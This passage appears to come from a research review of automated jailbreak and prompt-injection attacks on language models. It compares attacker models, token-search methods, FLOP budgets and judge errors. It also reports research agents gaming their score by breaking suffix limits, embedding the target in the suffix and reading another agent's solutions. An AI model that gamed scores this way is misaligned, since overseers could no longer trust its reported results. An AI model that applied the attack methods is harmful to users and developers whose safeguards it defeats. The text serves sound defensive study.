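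### Attackers that work without people

All these methods need someone to design the search. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver removed most of that work in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026). The attackers were four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each attacker got the same instructions and a harmful request to pursue. It then held a ten-turn conversation with a target model, planning its messages in notes that the target couldn't see. Across nine targets and 70 requests, the conversations produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models rated each reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

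The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score at least once. Each request had 360 chances, from 36 pairs of models and ten replies per conversation. Only 2.31% to 7.89% of individual replies got the top score, depending on the subject. Even at the lower rate, 360 independent replies would almost certainly include at least one success.

The results varied widely by model. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score on 90% of requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, which is two requests out of 70. These targets date from 2024 and 2025. All nine targets read discrete tokens, yet the same attackers using the same method succeeded on nearly all requests or nearly none, depending on the target.

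Reasoning seems to have mattered. When Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, as the attacker, only four of 900 replies got the top score, though that test covered one model and a small sample of requests. The attacks also still involved people, who had extensively tested the instructions given to the attackers. A brief order to attack, without further guidance, didn't seem to work.

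AgenticRed automates that design work too. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a small archive of attack systems that people had designed, along with their success rates, and had it write the code for new ones. Each system is a program that calls an attacker model, queries the target and uses a judge's scores to produce a readable attack. This sets it apart from work in which agents design algorithms for searching over tokens. In each generation GPT-5 writes a set $\mathcal{C}_n$ of candidate systems, and the best one on a small set of requests $d$ joins the archive:

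$$A_{n+1} \in \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{C}_n} \mathrm{ASR}(A, T, J, d).$$

Here $T$ is the target, $J$ the judge and ASR the attack success rate. Within six generations this produced a system that succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The rates on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B were 98% and 100%. PAIR and TAP had almost completely failed on Llama-2 in 2023. These early language-model attacks had failed to find readable texts that defeat its refusals, much as the early token searches failed to find solutions that Carlini and colleagues knew to exist.

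Yuan and colleagues then tried systems from these searches, unmodified, on closed models. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1, 88% to GPT-5.2 and 48% to Claude Haiku 4.5. (The table in *AgenticRed* gives 48% for Haiku, but the text gives 44%.) X-Teaming, a human-designed system, had already reached 95.5%, 75.5% and 47.5% on these three models, and it outperformed AgenticRed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67.9% to 60%. Automating the design raised success rates much less on these closed models than on the open ones.

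The search also depended on the two systems in its initial archive. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The number of queries needed may also limit the approach. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) rejects trial-and-error search over designs for prompt injection in favor of a design made by hand, because testing a design on even one case takes many queries to the target.

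### Refusals, repetition and faulty judges

An attacker model can fail in ways that a token optimizer can't, for example by refusing. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna, and GPT-3.5 did worst, succeeding 69% of the time compared with 88% for the open model Mixtral. They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training partly explained this. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew for ethical reasons once it recognized that it had succeeded. Qwen3 235B revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes confused the two roles and tried to prevent the attack.

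An attacker model's refusals are a weak obstacle to someone who holds its weights. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used a short round of further training to remove the refusals of 22 open models before using them as attackers. Refusals matter more if the best attacker models are closed.

Repetition is harder to remove. A language model tends to return to the same ideas, so a long search can cover little new ground. Chao and colleagues saw success drop when a conversation ran beyond 50 steps, because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. In AgenticRed, the repetition was in the design of the attack systems. All ten generations of systems in one run used crossover and mutation, techniques GPT-5 had presumably learned from published research. Yuan and colleagues did get more varied attacks by rewarding each successful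 text for how much its meaning differed from earlier ones.

The judge may cause the most trouble, because the search optimizes whatever the judge rewards. When Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three human annotators on 100 cases, GPT-4 wrongly counted 16% of the failures as successes. If such errors were independent, an attacker who never succeeded would still be judged successful at least once in ten tries 83% of the time. Real errors are less independent, but a search that stops at the first favourable verdict always selects for them. A token-forcing loss avoids this problem because it measures exactly how probable the target text is, but a model can begin with the target text and then give a useless answer.

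AgenticRed shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Five annotators checked 200 of its results. The judge had passed a quarter of the replies they considered failures, but they agreed with 91% of its positive verdicts, so most of the successes were real. On Llama-2-7B, however, where that judge reported 96% success, a second judge that grades the quality of answers gave an average score of 0.58 out of 1, so many of the answers may have been incomplete. Nasr and colleagues also found automatic judges unreliable and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

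Panfilov and colleagues kept two attacker models fixed, varied the judge, and found that the share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries hardly changed. A stronger judge only helped pick the best of the 25 texts. Someone who can check all the results afterwards therefore loses little by using a weak judge during the search.

### Stronger attackers against stronger targets

Even if stronger models write better attacks, progress would not necessarily make defences based on text inputs worthless, because the target models also improve. Panfilov and colleagues measured the effects of both attacker and target improvement with more than 600 pairs of models, running PAIR, TAP and two similar methods on 50 harmful requests. They rated each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

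Stronger models were better attackers, with a correlation above 0.84 between test score and average success. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which fits the idea that these attacks rely on persuasion. Stronger models were also harder targets. For a given target, success depended on the gap

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

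where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and the target's test scores. The success rate then follows

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\delta + c,$$

with median values of 1.73 for $k$ and −0.79 for $c$ across the targets. These values give the following predictions.

| Attacker's test score | Target's test score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
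| 80% | 80% | 31% |

A model already in use becomes easier to attack as better attackers appear, from 31% to 68% in this example. A new model that keeps up with the attackers stays at 31%. General progress therefore makes old models less safe without necessarily helping attackers against new ones. By the same reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers, whose abilities don't change, will gradually become less effective.

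*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found a similar symmetry when language models tried to change each other's answers. Reasoning made a model more persuasive and also harder to persuade.

The curve summarizes results for certain models and methods and need not hold for others. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so a developer can make a target more robust than the curve predicts. Training a model specifically to attack would probably also make it a stronger attacker than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues didn't test this and named it as a gap in their framework.

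In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against several defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker received a reward when a defender followed its injected instructions, and the defenders received one for resisting and finishing their original task. The attacker could query a defender repeatedly before submitting its final text, and it often had access to token probabilities as well as replies. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

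Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 writing a single attack did about as well as the human competitors. GPT-5.5 did better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did best. The researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

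They also found that revising one attack after each result worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of queries. In 2023, by contrast, Chao and colleagues found that most of PAIR's successes came in the first or second step of a conversation. Stronger attacker models seem to make better use of feedback.

Here too, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and training against many defenders reduced this. Some attackers also exploited ambiguities in the rules, so the automatic grader recorded a failure even though the defender had done nothing clearly wrong.

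OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its new models harder to attack. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. That rate is a poor measure of how GPT-5.6 would do against other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, apart from one case that the grader had scored wrongly. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts on kinds of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of training, although these attacks were especially strong and the grading contains some errors.

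GPT-5.6 is also more resistant to some kinds of input than others. GPT-Red had less training on images and on requests for forbidden content, and the image attacks in *Jailbreak Connectivity* succeeded on 41.9% of such requests to GPT-5.6.

Attackers therefore don't need a strong model to get around discreteness. PAIR did it in 2023 with models that are weak by today's standards, because an attack in ordinary language doesn't require solving the token-level problem. Training protected the targets that resisted. If training eventually blocks readable attacks, attackers will have to go back to images or to meaningless strings of tokens, and discreteness will matter again for those strings. Wallace and colleagues treat token-level optimization as complementary to their own method, so GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red don't guarantee that it would resist a good search over tokens.

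## The search methods compared at equal compute

The success rates in different studies are hard to compare, because each study chose its own requests, judge and budget. Published rates for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) on Llama-2, with a separate suffix for each request, range from 2% to 65.5%. A fairer comparison runs several methods under the same conditions and counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs) each one uses. A common estimate for a model with $N$ weights that processes $n$ tokens is

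$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2Nn, \qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4Nn.$$

Two studies count this way. Random search came first in one and near the bottom in the other.

### Harmful requests

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024. They tested every attack with the same 300 harmful requests, safety instructions and judge. They designed the study to measure the effect of a fluency filter, but the results below are without the filter. The random search is Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, including its handwritten prompt. AutoDAN and PAIR used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to write or vary their texts.

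| Attack | Average of ten models | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a handwritten prompt | 89% | 82% | 95% | 46% | 98% |
| GCG | 28% | 36% | 1% | 14% | 70% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 1% | 3% | 15% | 67% |
| PAIR | 13% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 3% | 14% | 0% | 32% |

Boreiko and colleagues concluded that searching over tokens works significantly better than recent attacks driven by language models. Random search certainly won, apparently without using more computation. Its median on 50 of the requests to Llama-2-7B was $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, one GCG step on the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B takes about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, so a full run of 500 steps would take about five times that median. Relying on a single attack can also be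 misleading, since anyone who had tried only GCG on Llama-3.2-1B would have thought the model almost immune.

The broader conclusion about language models is weaker. The winning attack combines a search over tokens with a prompt that people wrote in ordinary language. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a FLOP count leaves out the human work, since looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero FLOPs. They reply that such prompts have limited value because developers will probably patch them soon. Without random search, the advantage of token search is much smaller. AutoDAN, which also relies on ready-made prompts, did better than GCG on four of the ten models.

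The budgets weren't equal either, because each attack stopped by its own rule. PAIR ran 20 conversations of at most three steps each. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* gives $9.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per step for PAIR with a different attacker model. At that rate, 60 steps take about $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, roughly a thirtieth of a full GCG run. PAIR therefore reached its 13% with a small budget, but more steps might not have helped much, since Chao and colleagues found that most of its successes came early.

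### Random targets

The other comparison is *Claudini*'s benchmark of 33 human-designed methods. Each method gets $10^{17}$ FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten target tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The suffix is the only text the model receives besides its usual formatting. On a model with seven billion weights, this compute allows about 300,000 evaluations, close to the 256,000 in GCG's original setup. The task is hard because the suffix has only 1.5 bits of choice for each bit of the target, while Fort's search needed 8.3.

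The table shows the token-forcing loss (lower is better), averaged over the ten target tokens, for three of the five models and for all five together.

| Method | Uses gradients | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | yes | 4.04 | 3.69 | 2.05 | 3.43 |
| GCG | yes | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | yes | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
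| ADC | yes | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | yes | 11.17 | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| Random search | no | 12.03 | 9.82 | 12.74 | 12.33 |
| BEAST | no | 12.74 | 11.34 | 14.91 | 13.58 |
| Best-of-N | no | 15.39 | 13.59 | 16.63 | 15.73 |

(This I-GCG is a 2024 method that changes how GCG computes its gradient. It shares only its name with the 2025 method that starts from easier requests.)

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ with Llama-2's vocabulary and about 12.5 with Gemma's. Random search ended close to these values, so it had made little progress toward forcing the target. Even I-GCG's average loss of 3.43 corresponds to a probability of only about $10^{-15}$ for the full ten-token target. At this budget, premise 2 (that adversarial inputs take a lot of compute to find) holds fairly well for arbitrary text and human-designed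 methods.

At equal compute, GCG, projected gradient descent and ADC perform about equally well on average. This suggests that continuous relaxations can match GCG's coordinate search when they limit the error from rounding back to discrete tokens, as projected gradient descent and ADC do. GBDA, a relaxation that doesn't limit this error, performs much worse.

ADC's results varied greatly between models, which its average doesn't show. On Gemma-2-2B it had the lowest loss of all 33 methods, or a probability of about 76% per target token. On Qwen-2.5-7B it came fifteenth, with about 0.02% per token. Gemma-2-2B is smaller, so the same number of FLOPs allows more than twice as many steps, but GCG had that advantage too and only reached a loss of 1.78.

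A method's loss also depends on its settings. *Claudini* reports results after an automatic search tried 100 settings per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. The tuned settings lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. They lowered ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24, but raised its loss on Llama-2 from 6.63 to 10.89 and raised its five-model average. An average over five models is therefore a poor guide to which method will do best on a sixth.

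Some methods that had beaten GCG at getting past refusals did badly in this comparison, so a gain in efficiency on one task may not carry over to another. The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* averaged about 10.8, and Jacob Chacko and colleagues' relaxation averaged 16.5.

### Why the rankings differ

GCG, random search and BEAST are the only methods in both studies. GCG beat BEAST in both, so their results conflict only on random search. *Claudini* includes no attacks written by language models, so it neither supports nor contradicts Boreiko and colleagues' conclusion about them.

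*Claudini* removes most of what had made random search strong. To test the optimizer alone, it drops the handwritten prompt, the starting suffixes and the judge. It also requires the search to force ten unrelated tokens, whereas in Boreiko and colleagues' study the search had to raise the probability of one token that might open a compliant reply. *Claudini* warns that a method with a low rank in this benchmark isn't necessarily weak.

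The benchmark changed Best-of-N even more. It has no readable request to alter, so its version randomly changes a suffix and keeps any change that lowers the loss, instead of making independent tries. This version's poor result therefore gives no evidence about how well repeated sampling works against a chatbot.

Too many things changed between the two studies to tell which mattered most, but RAILS, the gradient-free attack by Nurlanov and colleagues, offers a clue. Its basic version did about as well as GCG at getting past Llama-2's refusals, but on *Claudini*'s random targets, RAILS had an average loss of 13.0 and GCG 4.4. RAILS never used a handwritten prompt, so removing one can't explain this gap, and the random target probably does.

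In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) provide similar evidence from prompt injection. They replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%.

Gradients thus seem to matter much more for random targets than for meaningful ones, probably because many different suffixes can raise the probability of a reply that is already plausible, so random swaps help fairly often. A 15-token suffix on Llama-2 has about 480,000 possible single swaps. If very few of them make a target of ten unrelated tokens more likely, even a rough gradient-based shortlist saves a great deal of testing. Confirming this would require running random search with and without its prompt on both kinds of target, using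 the same models.

Boreiko and colleagues' test is more realistic for an attacker who wants to get past refusals. *Claudini*'s test better represents an attacker who has no useful prompt to start from, perhaps because developers have trained their models against the known prompts. Such an attacker would benefit much more from white-box access.

### Newer language models as attackers

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) used a shared FLOP count to compare gradient-type optimization, language models that refine prompts, repeated sampling and genetic search. Prompt-based attacks tended to be the most efficient, and they improved more than optimization-based attacks from the same starting point. These results contradict the earlier findings of Boreiko and colleagues about language models.

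Wang and colleagues described each attack by a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. In its simplest form, the success after $C$ FLOPs is

$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right),$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest level the attack can reach and $C_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. Suppose attack A has a maximum of 60% and a $C_0$ of $10^{15}$, while attack B has a maximum of 90% and a $C_0$ of $10^{17}$. With $10^{16}$ FLOPs, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 9%. With $3 \times 10^{17}$, A is still at 60% but B has reached 86%. A ranking at equal compute can therefore reverse when the budget changes.

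The choice of attacker model also matters. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with the language-model attack TAP, using prompt injection against AI agents doing tasks such as handling email. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. When one injection had to work across many tasks on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 as the attacker model, but only 10.7% with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

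This fits Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are better attackers, and it may explain much of PAIR's poor result with Mixtral. But Hofer and colleagues didn't hold compute equal. TAP took 0.6 hours for a single-task attack and GCG took 1.5 hours, but these times exclude GPT-5's computation on OpenAI's machines. They also didn't compare TAP with random search inside a handwritten prompt, the winner of Boreiko and colleagues' test, so their result doesn't show that a modern language model would beat that method.

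Training the attacker model can help further. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 39.62% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 8.01% for the best handwritten template. The agent also completed the user's own task more often under the trained attack (64.81%) than under the template (33.93%), so the user had less reason to notice anything wrong. But fixed templates involve no search, so we can learn little about efficiency from this comparison. Reinforcement learning also succeeded against several of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

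A fair FLOP count for a trained attacker has to include its training. If training takes $C_{\text{train}}$ FLOPs, the attacker then attacks $n$ cases at $C_{\text{use}}$ each, and a fraction $p$ of those attacks succeed, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{C_{\text{train}}/n + C_{\text{use}}}{p}.$$

Suppose training an attacker takes $10^{20}$ FLOPs, each attack then takes $10^{14}$, and 40% succeed. Including training, the attacker uses an average of $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs per success over 100 cases, but only $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ over 10,000. A token search that takes $10^{17}$ FLOPs per case and succeeds 28% of the time uses $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ per success. The trained attacker uses less compute per success than the token search after about 700 cases.

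### What a FLOP count leaves out

Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can differ in how easily they are detected and how much memory they need. GCG runs its evaluations privately on the attacker's own hardware, while PAIR sends every attempt to the target, whose developer can record it and block the account. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG needed 72 GB of GPU memory and PAIR only 366 MB of ordinary memory. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, therefore records queries, running time and FLOPs separately. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling replies to it, because GCG uses most of its computation to find a prompt and best-of-N uses most of its computation to sample replies.

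An attacker without the target's weights needs a suffix found on another model to transfer. Hofer and colleagues selected cases in which GCG had found a working suffix for Qwen3-4B and tried the suffixes on other models. Single-task suffixes succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a transfer rate of 2%, each success takes 50 times as much compute as the search that produced the suffix. TAP could query GPT-5 directly, but it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Even so, its reusable injections worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task combinations.

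Judges can also distort a comparison. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared the labels with several judges' verdicts. The last column shows the success rate each judge would produce for an attack that actually succeeds 30% of the time.

| Judge | Successes missed | Failures passed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge, used in the main comparison | 18% | 4% | 27% |
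| Llama-3-70B with the JailbreakBench instructions | 42% | 3% | 20% |
| Llama-3-70B with the researchers' own instructions | 6% | 10% | 35% |

PAIR's measured success was between 2% and 4% on five of the six Llama models. A judge that wrongly counts 4% of failed attacks as successes could produce scores that high even if the attack never worked. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that checking only for refusal phrases is worse and significantly overestimates success.

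An attack can reach a low token-forcing loss and still fail. On Gemma-7B, random search quickly made the target token very likely, but the model often refused immediately after producing it. This helps explain why the strongest attack succeeded only 46% of the time on that model.

An optimized suffix may also stop working when the attacker sends it as text. A search might place the tokens "un" and "able" side by side, but the tokenizer may encode the resulting word as the single token "unable", which has a different embedding. *AdversariaLLM* warns that some published attacks work only on token sequences that no text can produce. Hofer and colleagues avoided many such cases by converting each candidate to text and back and rejecting those whose tokens changed. *Claudini* places no restriction on the suffixes in its random-target test, so some of its low losses may come from suffixes that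 can't be sent as text.

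## AI agents that design the search algorithms

Premise 3 is a forecast that finding adversarial text will stay difficult as methods improve. Until recently, people developed nearly all the improvements, so progress depended on how many researchers worked on the problem and how long they took to test an idea. AI agents can now do part of this work. An agent here is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next.

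A research agent writes an optimizer, a program that takes any model and target and searches for a suffix. People can then run the optimizer without the agent. The attacker models in PAIR and TAP instead write the attack text themselves and start again with each new request.

### The Claudini experiment

The benchmark of 33 human-designed methods in *Claudini* was the starting point for an experiment in automating this research. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, running in a coding tool. The researchers gave it the code and results of all 33 methods and a program that scores new ones. If a method $M$ turns a model with weights $\theta$ and a target $\mathbf{t}$ into a suffix $M(\theta, \mathbf{t})$, the agent's task was to find

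$$M^* = \arg\min_M \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\left(M(\theta, \mathbf{t}^{(j)})\right)$$

among methods that stay within a fixed number of FLOPs. An ordinary attack minimizes the token-forcing loss $\mathcal{L}$ over suffixes, whereas the agent minimizes its average over $n$ targets by changing the algorithm.

In each round, the agent read the existing code and results, wrote a new optimizer, ran it and inspected the losses. The new optimizer was then added to the library. The loop ran on its own, though the researchers could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck.

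As in the benchmark, each target was ten random tokens, the suffix had 15 tokens and each attack could use $10^{17}$ FLOPs. Random targets have no meaning for an optimizer to exploit, so a lower loss should reflect a better search. The agent ran about 100 experiments on five such targets, attacking Qwen-2.5-7B first, Llama-2-7B from experiment 20 and Gemma-7B from experiment 64. The researchers tested the agent's algorithms on targets it had never seen, using these three models and two others.

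The baselines were the benchmark's tuned versions of 25 human-designed methods. The tuning program, Optuna, uses the results of past trials to choose which numerical settings to try next. It ran 2,500 trials in total, all on Qwen, and its best training loss was 1.41. The agent beat that by its sixth experiment and reached a loss of 0.12 by its 82nd.

A method can reach a low training loss by fitting the five training targets without working on others. Optuna's training loss, for example, kept falling after its loss on held-out targets had stopped improving. The table therefore gives losses on held-out targets, averaged over the ten target tokens. The agent did not use Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B when designing the algorithms.

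| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, tuned by Optuna | 2.24 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Best human-designed method for each model | 2.24 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 2.01 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Agent, experiment 15 | 0.63 | 3.11 | 4.39 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.88 |
| Agent, experiment 53 | 0.72 | 3.30 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.85 |
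| Agent, experiment 82 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

I-GCG (again the 2024 method of that name) had the lowest average loss of the tuned methods, 2.51. The agent lowered this to 1.85, which raises the typical probability of each target token from 8% to 16% and that of a whole ten-token target from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$. Neither method can therefore reliably force random text on all five models. On Qwen alone, the agent's best method gives each token a probability of about 76% and the whole target about 7%, while tuned I-GCG gives the whole target about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

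The gains are uneven across models. The agent ran 44 experiments on Llama-2-7B, yet all its methods did worse on that model than tuned GCG, the best human-designed method for it. On Gemma-2-2B, they all did worse than ADC, Hu and colleagues' relaxation, with its original settings. An attacker who knew in advance which human-designed method suited each model would average 2.00, close to the agent's 1.85. Choosing among the agent's methods with the same knowledge would give an average of 1.53.

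Most of the progress also came early. By experiment 15 the agent's method already averaged 1.88, and the remaining experiments lowered the average by just 0.03. Up to that point the agent had worked only on Qwen, the one model Optuna used, and it was already well ahead of Optuna. Its later use of two more models therefore doesn't explain its lead.

### Transfer to a hardened model

The researchers next tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of 50 tasks, the attacker had to make the model give a fixed one-word answer instead of doing what the user asked. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 tasks, and the best tuned baseline succeeded in 41. The agent had not developed its methods on this model or for prompt injection, so their advantage on random tokens carried over to a more realistic attack.

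The test was easier than forcing ten random tokens, since a single ordinary word is a more likely output. Each attack could use $10^{18}$ FLOPs, ten times the earlier budget, but a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much computation per evaluation. The gap depends on how much effort went into the baselines, and an earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported 56% for the best baseline. The researchers also fed the optimized tokens directly to the model, and some of these suffixes might tokenize differently if an attacker sent them as text.

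In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the MetaSecAlign defence in 96% of cases with a search guided by a language model. The new result is therefore more informative about progress in token search than about whether this kind of model can be broken. In separate runs, agent-designed algorithms also clearly outperformed human-designed ones against an open model that screens messages for safety.

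### What the agent changed

The best methods combined two published ideas: ADC, which gradually narrows mixtures of tokens, and a way of scaling gradients that I-GCG had used with coordinate search.

The scaling relies on how a transformer is built. Each block adds its output to its input, so it computes $y = x + f(x)$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $f$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $g + J^\top g$. The first term comes straight past the block and the second comes through it. The method replaces this sum by

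$$g + \gamma J^\top g, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

which gives the direct path more relative weight. In a stack of blocks, the part of the gradient that has passed through $k$ of them shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma$ were 0.8, a path through ten blocks would keep about a tenth of its strength. The result is no longer the true gradient, but the true gradient is itself a poor guide to changes as large as a token swap.

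The agent's best combination did better than either idea alone. On held-out targets for Qwen, it reached a loss of 0.27, compared with 5.24 for tuned ADC and 2.47 for tuned coordinate search with gradient scaling. Combining ideas didn't always work. When the agent added the same scaling to projected gradient descent, the training loss was 8.66, and other experiments ended above 12, about as bad as random search. The agent couldn't reliably predict which combinations would work, but it could try one and discard it if it failed. Once it had a good design, it mostly adjusted numbers, and 46 of its later versions differed from one earlier version only in their settings.

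A second agent, based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination and reached a held-out loss of 0.24 on Qwen. *Claudini* suggests that this design may be a local optimum, better than similar designs but not necessarily the best possible. An agent based on GPT-5.5 reached a loss of 2.10, only slightly better than tuned I-GCG, and one based on GLM-5.1 did worse than tuned I-GCG, with a loss of 3.64.

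The agent's newer ideas were ways of escaping local optima, which here are suffixes that no small change improves. One version replaced some tokens at random after too many steps without improvement. Another saved its best mixture and returned to it before making random changes. A third used iterated local search, which searches until progress stops, changes a few tokens, searches again and keeps the new result if it is better. That technique is new to this problem but has been in optimization handbooks since at least 2003.

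These ideas didn't produce the lowest losses on random targets. The first two reached training losses of 0.37 and 0.90, compared with 0.12 for the plain combination. The researchers reported that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". They suspect this is partly due to their setup, because the agent learned only from complete attack runs, while a person can stop a run halfway and examine what is going wrong. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

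### Dependence on earlier research

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen with GCG as the only method supplied, to test how much the agents had relied on the library. The agents could still use the internet, though nobody told them to look for other attacks.

| Agent | Best training loss with 33 methods | Best training loss with GCG alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
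| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

With GCG alone, Opus did worse than Optuna had done by tuning human-designed methods (1.41). Even this result relied partly on other people's work, because Opus found a published method online that screens candidates with a small model, and downloaded such a model to use it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. So the agents were good at using seven years of published research but did not replace it. This limitation does little to help defenders, because the research is public and attackers only have to assemble the library once.

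The agents also needed supervision. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score, which researchers call reward hacking. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and began each run from the previous run's best suffix. The reported training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but performance on held-out cases didn't improve. By its eighth attempt, GPT-5.5 had noticed that a 15-token suffix has room to include the ten-token target and ask the model to repeat it. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked up that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

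Testing on held-out targets exposed the first kind of cheating but not the second, because the second is a shortcut that works on any target. Its held-out loss was 0.04, lower than that of every genuine method. Only the test on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned baselines, showed that it wasn't a better optimizer. An unsupervised agent can therefore waste much of its budget improving a poorly chosen score.

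### Attacking defences from their published code

The Claudini agents had clean code and a ready-made score. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without such preparation. The agents received the code of defences for image classifiers and had to produce images that the classifiers would mislabel. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Of the 75 defences, 51 came from the code of real research projects, and 24 were known defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse.

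The best rates in that first version, from March 2025, were 21% on real defences and 75% on exercises. They came from different models, though people often quote them together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and 18 of the exercises.

The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable, so that it could compute gradients. It carried out a working one-step gradient attack on 13 and a working multi-step attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version lacks.

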